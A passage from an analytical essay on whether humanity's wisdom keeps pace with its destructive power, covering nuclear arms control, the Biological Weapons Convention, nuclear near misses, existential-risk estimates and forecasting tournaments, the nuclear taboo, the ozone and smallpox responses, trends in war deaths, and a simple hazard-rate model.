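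President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, though without inspections. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not accept. Both countries have spare warheads in storage and room for more on their missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that they could nearly double their deployed arsenals, though it considers an increase that large highly unlikely. Crews could load bombers within days or weeks, but filling every submarine missile would take many months and leave commanders with less choice about how many warheads to fire.

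Losing the information may matter as much as losing the limits. Each side used to know roughly what weapons the other had, and now planners on both sides have more reason to assume the worst. Britain and France have also become more secretive about their arsenals.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticizes this as weaker than a 2022 statement in which their three countries, with Britain and France, also endorsed the eventual goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five countries have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament. The association campaigns for arms control,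 so it was likely to be disappointed, but it is right that no negotiations on new limits are under way.

Some of this reflects a harder problem as well as worse management. A treaty between two countries with similar arsenals is easier to design than one that includes China, which has about 620 warheads and refuses to discuss limits while the other two have thousands. But fewer people now work on such problems, too. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the MacArthur Foundation had supplied about 45 percent of the charitable funding for work on nuclear risk before it withdrew, and that experts then had to leave the field.

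Management of biological weapons was much weaker from the start. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, still has no inspectors. Its Implementation Support Unit, a small office in Geneva, organises meetings and helps countries carry out the convention. Ord reported in *The Precipice* that the convention had four employees and a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has around 500 staff. The support unit also seeks voluntary contributions for some of its work, such as helping African countries carry out the convention. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) lists a single grant for similar work of 4.5 million Canadian dollars over three years. Each year's share is roughly three-quarters of the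 unit's reported yearly budget.

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification among its topics. The group ended its ninth session in August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, and a week later its main draft reached its seventh revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But CBW Events, which follows these meetings closely, points out in another dispatch that biological weapons have not become widespread over the past half-century, though many commentators feared they would, and gives the convention some of the credit. This weak institution may be more effective than its budget suggests, or few governments may have wanted these weapons anyway.

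COVID-19 gave governments a strong reason to prepare for something worse. Ord had heard experts predict panic and heavy spending followed by neglect, but he found that Britain and the United States largely skipped the first stage. He also thought that the World Health Organization and the American public health agency, the CDC, had performed worse than he expected, perhaps because their skills had decayed over decades without a comparable emergency. Research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them continued much as before, even though investigators were about evenly split on whether a laboratory leak had started the pandemic.

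Governments have taken some useful steps since. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines, for later talks. The United States left the organisation in January 2026. Scientists have made much more progress than diplomats. Before COVID-19, by Ord's account, developing a new vaccine had always taken at least ten years, and in 2020 several teams did it within one. Maintaining that speed depends on continued support, and in August 2025 the American health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, one of the technologies that made it possible.

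### Comparing the two records

For nuclear weapons, the gap probably narrowed for about thirty years and has widened again over the last ten. Between 1986 and the mid-2010s, arsenals shrank, and for much of that time treaties and inspections improved. Since then, the number of usable warheads has risen while treaties have lapsed. The period of narrowing, which a comparison of only 1945 and 2026 would miss, counts against any version of the wisdom gap argument in which the gap always widens.

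Biology fits the argument better. Many more laboratories can now make and alter viruses, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing how to verify a ban agreed in 1972. Many DNA suppliers check their orders for dangerous sequences, but most countries do not require them to. The main reason for doubt is that the science that makes new pathogens easier to build also helps researchers develop vaccines against them.

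Climate change shows that power can grow while the risk of the very worst outcome falls. Ord lowered his view of the existential risk from climate change for two reasons. Emissions are no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because of efforts to reduce them. Climate scientists have also narrowed their likely range for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range is evidence that the danger had been smaller all along, not that it has fallen.

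The two records can't be combined into a single total because nobody has a common measure for them. If DNA becomes fifty times cheaper and the support unit hires one more person, the gap has probably widened, but it makes no sense to say it has widened fiftyfold. Budgets can't serve as the common measure because they track effort rather than results, and even well-funded inspectors might mistake a secret weapons laboratory for a vaccine laboratory.

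### Three nuclear near misses

Near misses are a more direct test because they show how well the controls worked when they were needed. Historians differ on how to interpret the documents and testimony behind the best-known cases.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya gathered the submariners' testimony in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005). No published log confirms Orlov's story, and other veterans of the flotilla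 have doubted it. If he was right, the outcome depended on Arkhipov being aboard B-59 rather than one of the flotilla's other three submarines.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level. A secret review by President George H. W. Bush's intelligence advisers concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without realising it, and that officers such as Perroots had acted correctly but had relied on instinct because nobody had given them proper guidance.

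Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using records from the Soviet side, he argues that Moscow never believed an attack was imminent. In his account, Perroots avoided an unnecessary escalation but did not prevent a war. In both accounts, American commanders knew very little about how the exercise looked from Moscow.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists regard the incident as one of the most dangerous moments since the Cold War. Others doubt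 that Yeltsin ever came near a decision, since relations with the West were good and a surprise attack would hardly have begun with one rocket.

In all three cases someone lacked information that somebody else had, which supports the claim that institutions were inadequate to their task. The cases are much weaker evidence that the danger has been rising. They come from three very different decades, and the 1995 alarm happened while both arsenals were shrinking fast. The lack of an equally famous case since then isn't very reassuring, because records of one could still be secret, as the review of Able Archer was for 25 years.

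A two-week crisis can carry more risk of nuclear war than decades of calm. Ord notes that leaders at the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis put the chance of nuclear war at between 10 and 50 percent. If the true chance was 30 percent, the crisis carried as much risk as 77 years at just under 0.5 percent a year, but if it was 1 percent, the equivalent is only about 0.013 percent a year. Historians who have read the same documents could reasonably choose either figure.

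### Estimates of the total risk

Ord's one in six is a judgment about the next hundred years. He used available research and expert opinion to estimate how likely each danger was to destroy humanity's potential, and did not calculate the overall figure from the records of power and management. He has explained his figure for AI, for example, as the product of two guesses: about an even chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a one in five chance that they then lose control of the future. He also assumed that people would respond to the dangers as they became clearer, so his figures already allow for some improvement in management.

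His estimates vary hugely between dangers. He put all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unforeseen human-made dangers at another 1 in 30, and AI at 1 in 10. Nuclear war, which has the best historical record, accounts for less than 1 percent of his total, mainly because he knew of no established way in which a war with existing arsenals would kill everyone. AI accounts for more than half. Without his AI estimate, the total risk would be roughly 9 percent.

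*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude" and are not precise, and expresses concern that readers will fix on them anyway. When Ord returned to the estimates in 2024, he gave no new numbers and said none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and that from nuclear war had risen, partly because he expected New START to expire and arsenals to grow. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

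The largest attempt to collect other people's estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events). Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked for decades, the organisers rewarded participants for giving convincing reasons and for predicting what the others would say.

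According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent. The two groups' medians were further apart, in relative terms, on extinction.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
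|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Ord's estimates should be higher than the others because they include existential catastrophes that people could survive, so it is surprising that his figure for nuclear war is lower than the experts' figure. The superforecasters also thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought engineered pathogens were about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. People who agree that the total risk is worrying may still disagree about which threats are most serious.

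Four months of argument barely brought the two groups closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because the right answers would not be known any time soon. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which Ord is a leading figure, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been the ones who took the subject most seriously. The experts' forecasts are therefore not fully independent support for Ord's estimates.

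The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups' accuracy on 38 near-term questions that have now been settled, and finds almost no difference. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly, and both overestimated progress in green technology. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Those who did well on these questions were no more likely to give high estimates of extinction risk than low ones, so a good record over three years is little help in deciding whose view of 2100 to trust.

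The wording of a question can affect the answer more than anything the respondent knows. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in percentages put the chance of extinction at a median of 5 percent, while people who saw the question in terms of odds put it at 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody knows by how much, and even a tenth of that effect would be far larger than the difference between the two groups' estimates.

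More basically, these estimates describe how large the risk is, but the wisdom gap argument needs to show that it has been growing. Nobody ran such a tournament in 1950 or 1986. Ord has reason to think the risk has risen, since most of his total comes from technologies that barely existed then, but this inference depends on his estimates for those technologies.

The Doomsday Clock is a series of expert judgments, going back to 1947, about how close humanity is to destroying itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, expresses each judgment as a time to midnight. Its Science and Security Board chooses the setting each year after consulting a group that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). In January 2026 the Bulletin moved the hands four seconds forward, the closest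 to midnight they have ever been. At the end of the Cold War the Clock stood at 17 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026).

The Clock's setting is a considered judgment by well-informed people, not a measurement. No formula turns warheads or emissions into seconds, and the board and the dangers it considers have changed over the years. The Bulletin kept the Clock at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis, then moved it back to twelve the next year. Taken literally, the settings would mean that October 1962 was about five times safer than today.

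### What survival can show

Humanity's survival so far is flawed evidence about catastrophic risk, though it might seem firmer than anyone's opinion. People can only find themselves in a history that allowed them to exist, so their record leaves out the events they want to count. This is called an observer selection effect. Suppose that a thousand planets each produce a civilization and that 990 of them are wiped out early on. Historians on the other ten would all find an unbroken record of survival, and they might conclude that their planets were safe.

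The problem is most serious for events that would kill everyone, because no one would be left to record them. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is fairly ordinary, though rather weak, evidence about the risk. The problem still applies to some extent, because a war that killed most people would leave fewer people to record it.

There are ways around the problem for natural risks. One is to use records that do not depend on human survival. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, its average risk of extinction is about 1 in 10,000 per century, which matches Ord's figure for natural risk to humans. Another is to consider when in their species' history intelligent beings would expect to live. If natural extinctions were very common, few species would last long, so most such beings would live early in their species' history. Humans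 today live well past the beginning of theirs, which is some evidence that the risk is low.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall made the argument from humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival more precise in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They concluded that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year. At 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 0.1 percent per century, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. They also modelled observer selection and found it unlikely to change the result much. The bound assumes that conditions have stayed roughly the same. Air travel and crowded farms can turn a natural virus into a partly human-made danger, though modern medicine reduces that danger.

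Human-made risks have no comparable record. By the same one-in-ten standard, 81 years of survival since the first atomic bombs rules out only extinction risks above about 94 percent per century. If the risk had been one in six per century throughout that time, humanity would have had an 86 percent chance of reaching 2026. The record for engineered viruses is even shorter.

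## Evidence that morality and institutions keep pace

Optimists can make a stronger case from what people have done about the risks they created than from humanity's survival so far, which is weak evidence about those risks. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later only nine do, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Health workers wiped out smallpox, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to stop making the chemicals that damaged it. If these cases are typical, the second step of the wisdom gap argument, that wisdom grows more slowly than power, is wrong.

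### The nuclear taboo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, though many American leaders in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary ones. Armies had usually come to accept new weapons in the past. Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them.

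The usual explanation for why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 is deterrence. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) called this explanation wrong or incomplete, while granting that luck played some part. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't easily explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in its 1991 war with Iraq, which had none. She argued that a taboo had developed, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. Non-use alone doesn't show that people hold this belief, so she needs separate evidence, which she finds partly in treaties, diplomats' statements and officials' private moral worries.

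In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) gave much of the credit for the taboo against using nuclear weapons to protesters, the United Nations and countries without the bomb. The American government resisted the taboo because it wanted to keep the right to use its weapons. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form. If she is right, people with no control over the weapons changed moral attitudes to them within about twenty years. That is a good reply to Russell's fear in *Icarus* that technology would mostly help rulers steer opinion.

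Several researchers have tested the taboo by asking people about imaginary wars. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked several hundred Americans about an attack on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. When nuclear and conventional strikes had the same chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to about half when the conventional strike was only half as likely to work. Those who rejected the nuclear strike seemed mainly worried about setting a precedent for other countries.

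Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) used a harsher scenario, in which war began with an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier that killed 2,403 sailors, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. YouGov surveyed 620 Americans in 2015, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. Respondents chose between an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians.

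The main result of *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* was that 56 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When a different group read that conventional bombs would kill the same number of civilians, 67 percent preferred bombing to invasion. The 11-point difference suggests some special aversion to nuclear weapons, but not much. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying the "most shocking finding" was that 60 percent would approve of killing two million civilians to avoid the invasion.

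In 2024, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues presented 2,957 Americans with a similar war scenario and varied the number of soldiers at risk (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2026).

| Iranian civilians the strike would kill | Support when the scenario gave no troop losses | Support when 40,000 troops would otherwise die |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13.8% | 50% |
| 2 million | 14.8% | 35.9% |

More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers. Some explained that 40,000 soldiers seemed like a lot compared with 100,000 civilians but very few compared with two million. Slovic and colleagues attributed part of the result to "psychic numbing", in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Anders described much the same failure in the 1950s.

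These results rule out a taboo in the strict sense, which would put nuclear use beyond consideration whatever the stakes. They are weaker evidence about what governments would do, because answering a survey has no consequences and none of the targets could strike back with nuclear weapons. The same was true of experiments in the United States and India that Lawfare reported, where between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. American approval of President Truman's decision to bomb Japan also fell from 85 percent just after the war to 45 percent by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

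The taboo is probably stronger among officials, officers and diplomats than among the public. That makes it real but rather fragile, because a leader who wanted to break it would have to overcome resistance from a few colleagues but might have the voters' support.

Two recent conflicts were hard tests of nuclear restraint. Bunn's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in 2022 American agencies saw a 50 percent chance that President Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never did, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought the first large air, missile and drone battle between nuclear-armed states. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that India attacked bases that probably have nuclear roles, but that both sides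 took steps to avoid escalation.

The fall in warheads since 1986 is evidence of better relations more than of a moral change. Woolf (2026) writes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that the treaties of the 1970s limited missile launchers but not warheads. The treaties that cut warheads came in the 1980s and after the Cold War, when relations between Washington and Moscow had improved and they decided they could manage with fewer weapons. Governments that reduced their arsenals for that reason may well rebuild them when relations worsen.

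### Smallpox, gene splicing and the ozone layer

The campaign against smallpox is perhaps the best example of rival powers working together. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, ran the intensified programme that began in 1967. Health workers looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient instead of trying to vaccinate everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

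But no government had an interest in keeping smallpox in circulation, so the campaign faced no conflict like the one that defeated the Baruch Plan. It was also late, since Edward Jenner had demonstrated vaccination in 1796. The virus remained in laboratories, and in 1978 it escaped from one in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. According to Ken Alibek, a defector who had helped run the secret Soviet weapons programme, the Soviet government produced smallpox as a weapon even though it had proposed eradication.

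Biologists acted much earlier with gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment because colleagues feared it might spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest work. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched laboratory precautions to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded in June 1976, only three years after the first transfer of spliced genes into bacteria.

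This is a clear case of action before damage, and biologists appear to have respected the pause. But the pause was easy in some ways. Few laboratories were involved, none had built a business on the technique, and the pause delayed most of them by only months. The danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, so nobody had to maintain a painful restriction for decades. Soviet weapons scientists were also free to use the same techniques in secret.

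The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of CFCs, was a harder achievement because a profitable industry already depended on them.

| Year | Step | Years since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs will destroy ozone | 0 |
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC spray cans | 4 |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica | 11 |
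| 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| 1989 | The protocol takes effect | 15 |
| 1996 | Rich countries end nearly all CFC production | 22 |
| 2010 | Developing countries do the same | 36 |
| about 2066 | Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level | 92 |

The last date comes from the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that most of the world would recover by about 2040.

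Governments acted to protect the ozone layer partly out of foresight and partly out of alarm. The ban on CFC spray cans came before anyone had observed an ozone hole. International talks then moved slowly until the discovery of the hole made them more urgent. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, so the signatories were still relying partly on a prediction.

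The protocol also gave countries reasons to join and comply. Members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders, and from 1990 rich members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories. In 2018 air samples showed scientists that someone was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of the new production to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Leaded petrol, which the engineer Thomas Midgley introduced before he helped develop CFCs, took far longer to correct. Doctors warned about it at a US government conference in 1925, US regulators began to phase it out about fifty years later, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Ozone and lead support opposite conclusions, and nobody has timed the response to a fair sample of hazards, so these cases show that institutions can keep up, but not that they usually do.

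### Whether violence has declined

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the centuries. Homicide rates in Western Europe, for example, fell ten- to fiftyfold after the late Middle Ages. Worldwide, the yearly rate of battle deaths fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War to less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. Pinker credited stronger states, trade, wider sympathy and better reasoning, but did not claim that the decline was bound to continue.

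His critics have focused on war, where a few conflicts dominate the record. The two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in wars between states over the past two centuries. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large events are rare but much more common than the ordinary ones would suggest. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so if you measure a thousand adults, the next one will almost certainly not be ten times as tall as the tallest so far.

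Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) used methods designed for rare, extreme events to study about two thousand years of armed conflict. They estimated that the true average size of a conflict is at least three times the average in the historical record, because most periods of history don't include the worst events. They also found no sign that a large conflict becomes more or less likely as time passes since the last one.

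Aaron Clauset (2018) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that an unchanging underlying risk of war could quite easily produce both the terrible decades before 1945 and the calmer ones after. By his estimate, the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

A rough calculation from his figures shows why. A war that killed at least 7,000 soldiers began about every three and a half years. In his fitted curve, a war ten times larger is only about 3.4 times rarer, so about one in 47 of these wars would kill ten million or more. A war that deadly would begin about every 165 years on average. If human conduct did not improve at all, the chance of going 81 years without one would be about 61 percent.

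If better institutions had halved the frequency of these giant wars, the chance of the long peace would be 78 percent. That is only about 1.3 times the chance without the improvement, so anyone who was unsure whether institutions had reduced the risk should remain nearly as unsure. But critics can't use the test as evidence that the risk was not halved, because it can't detect a change of that size. Clauset says that his result does not rule out the proposed causes of peace.

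In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller also disputed Pinker's choice of measure. Deaths per head of world population can fall merely because the population grows, so he counted how often countries that could plausibly fight each other did so. By this measure, conflict did not become rarer until the Cold War ended. He also found that wars had not become less deadly to the countries in them, and estimated that a new war between states has about a 2 percent chance of being worse for its combatants than the First World War. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård (2020), however, found a shift towards smaller wars, most likely in the mid-1960s.

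The record of war since these books appeared has not helped the optimists' case. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted about 200,000 battle deaths in 2022, mostly in Ethiopia and Ukraine. That is around 2.5 per 100,000 people, several times the rate of the early 2000s but roughly a tenth of the rate during the Korean War. In 2024 researchers counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most in records going back to 1946. Russia was still firing missiles at Ukraine in May 2026, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, lists the return of war between technologically advanced states among the main causes of current insecurity.

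Even if Pinker is right that most violence has declined, the wisdom gap argument could still hold. A fall in homicide makes ordinary life much safer and may be good evidence of moral progress, but the argument is about a rare event that would kill nearly everyone. The risk of such an event could grow even as a society becomes less violent in ordinary years.

### Knowledge and wealth as protection

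Other optimists think the contrast between power and wisdom is misleading, because the knowledge that makes a society powerful also protects it. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that every evil is due to a lack of knowledge, and that people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics allow. He defined wealth as the range of physical changes a society can bring about, which is almost exactly what "power" means in the wisdom gap argument. In his view, a society that slows down to be safe will have fewer means of solving the next unforeseen problem.

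The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a related argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody can predict most dangers, so societies should build up general resources, such as money, skills and hospitals, that are useful against almost any danger.

In early 2010, earthquakes struck Haiti and Chile. Haiti's killed at least 100,000 people by most estimates. Chile's released about 500 times as much energy and killed roughly 500 people. It was deeper and farther from a capital city, but Chile was also much richer and enforced strict building codes.

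This is good evidence about dangers that would exist whatever people knew, but it applies poorly to dangers that knowledge creates. Learning to build stronger houses doesn't help anyone cause earthquakes, but a biologist who learns how viruses spread may also learn how to make one spread faster. Deutsch replies that open societies correct their errors and should therefore be able to stay ahead of their enemies. That may often be true, but a solvable problem can still be fatal if the solution comes too late, and Deutsch accepts that success isn't guaranteed.

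In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer extends the optimistic case from knowledge to morals, arguing that moral progress happens mainly in institutions rather than in individual minds. In his account, people try new ways of living, campaign against unfair ones and preserve what works in laws and customs, so each generation starts from a better place. His slogan, from Ralph Waldo Emerson, is "things refuse to be mismanaged for long". Emerson's examples include a government that taxes too heavily and collects nothing, and juries that refuse to convict when punishments are too cruel.

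Institutions that store past lessons would also explain how conduct can improve faster than human nature does. But the corrections Emerson describes begin only after mismanagement has started to hurt. His rule is reassuring about taxes because a few years of bad taxes do no permanent damage.

### Learning by trial and error

Haldane expected people to improve in this way, after science had made an old evil unbearable. He welcomed inventions that made moral progress "the naked alternative to destruction". Most of the successes fit his theory fairly well. Smallpox had killed people for thousands of years before governments joined to fight it. Protesters against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima and the fallout from tests, and the hole in the ozone layer made the ozone talks more urgent.

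The response to the Cuban Missile Crisis fits a milder version of the theory. As Woolf recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link, the Hot Line, in June 1963, eight months after the crisis. The test ban treaty followed that August. Hardly anyone had died in the crisis, so a bad enough scare can sometimes prompt reform as a disaster would. However, it has to frighten people who can make changes, and leaders often don't find out how close they came to disaster until decades later.

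Trial and error works best when small failures come before large ones, but heavy tails make that order unreliable. Governments that prepared for a repeat of the worst war so far would be badly unprepared for a much larger one. If Clauset's curve holds beyond the wars he studied, a war that breaks the record for deaths has about a 30 percent chance of killing at least ten times as many people as the previous record holder.

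Small failures sometimes come before large ones only by luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. He thought that if industry had happened to use bromine compounds instead, an ozone hole might have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, and scientists would hardly have had time to work out what was happening.

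When a harm would leave no second chance, people have to act beforehand, and they have done so several times. Besides Asilomar and the American spray-can ban, governments agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers. After astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, NASA set out to find the large asteroids that could hit Earth, and by 2011 it had found more than 90 percent of those over a kilometre wide. In most of these cases, restraint or prevention required little sacrifice, and nobody had to give up a weapon or an industry they already relied on.

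The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main exception. Many governments that could have built nuclear weapons gave up the option, even though some valued it highly, before any two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war. In return, the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to work towards disarmament, and several of the governments that gave up the option also relied on American protection. Both parts of that bargain now look less secure. In May 2026 the treaty's members ended their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document, and SIPRI reports that several countries without nuclear weapons are giving such weapons a larger place in their defence plans.

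## Why the relative speed of power and wisdom matters

Institutions can improve every decade and still leave people in more danger if the dangers grow faster. A small model helps show how much depends on this difference in speed.

### An invented example

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Suppose that it rises in proportion to power and falls in proportion to wisdom:

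hazard rate = k × power ÷ wisdom

The constant k sets the initial hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year. If power doubles every 20 years and wisdom every 40, the risk over a century is as follows.

1. After 40 years, power is four times as great and wisdom twice as great, so the hazard rate has doubled to 0.2 percent. It keeps doubling every 40 years, so after t years it is 0.001 × 2^(t/40).
2. Adding up this rate over 100 years gives 0.001 × (40 ÷ ln 2) × (2^2.5 − 1), or about 0.27.
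3. The chance of survival is e^(−0.27), or about 76 percent, so the risk is about 24 percent.

If the two growth rates swap places, the hazard rate halves every 40 years. Adding it up over all future time gives only 0.001 × (40 ÷ ln 2), or about 0.058, a total risk of about 6 percent.

| Power doubles every | Wisdom doubles every | Yearly hazard after a century | Risk in the first century | Risk over all future time |
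|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 40 years | 0.57% | 24% | certain |
| 20 years | 20 years | 0.1% | 10% | certain |
| 40 years | 20 years | 0.02% | 5% | 6% |

All these numbers are invented. The formula also assumes that safety depends on the ratio of wisdom to power rather than the difference between them, a question Ord leaves open.

Even so, the model shows why growth rates matter more than levels in the long run. If the people in the top row became twice as wise overnight, their risk over the first century would fall from 24 to 13 percent. But after 40 years the hazard rate would be back at 0.1 percent and still rising, so the added wisdom would only have delayed the rise in risk by 40 years.

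### State risk and transition risk

Slowing power and wisdom by the same factor leaves the ratio of their growth rates unchanged and can increase the total risk, so the gap between them is not by itself a reason to slow everything down. If both grew twice as fast in the bottom row, the hazard rate would halve every 20 years, and the total risk would fall from about 6 percent to 3.

Whether speed helps depends on the kind of risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks, which he also calls step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from passing through a change, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes.

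Suppose humanity must spend a century facing a 0.2 percent risk of destruction each year before good defences arrive. The total risk is about 18 percent. If everything moves twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 10 percent. Now suppose that the danger comes instead from five experiments, each with a 4 percent chance of destroying humanity. The total risk is again about 18 percent, whether scientists run the experiments over 50 years or 100.

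The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner prove the result about state risk more generally in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, the risk people run at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time they spend there. Faster progress shortens that time at every level, which lowers the total risk if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough for survival to be possible. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't change that. A permanent acceleration sometimes can, if the hazard rate was already falling but too slowly.

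However, the date also matters to people alive now. Doubling both growth rates in the top row of the table would raise the risk in the first century from 24 to 59 percent. Someone who cared mainly about their children and grandchildren would have good reason to object, even though the long-run outcome would be the same.

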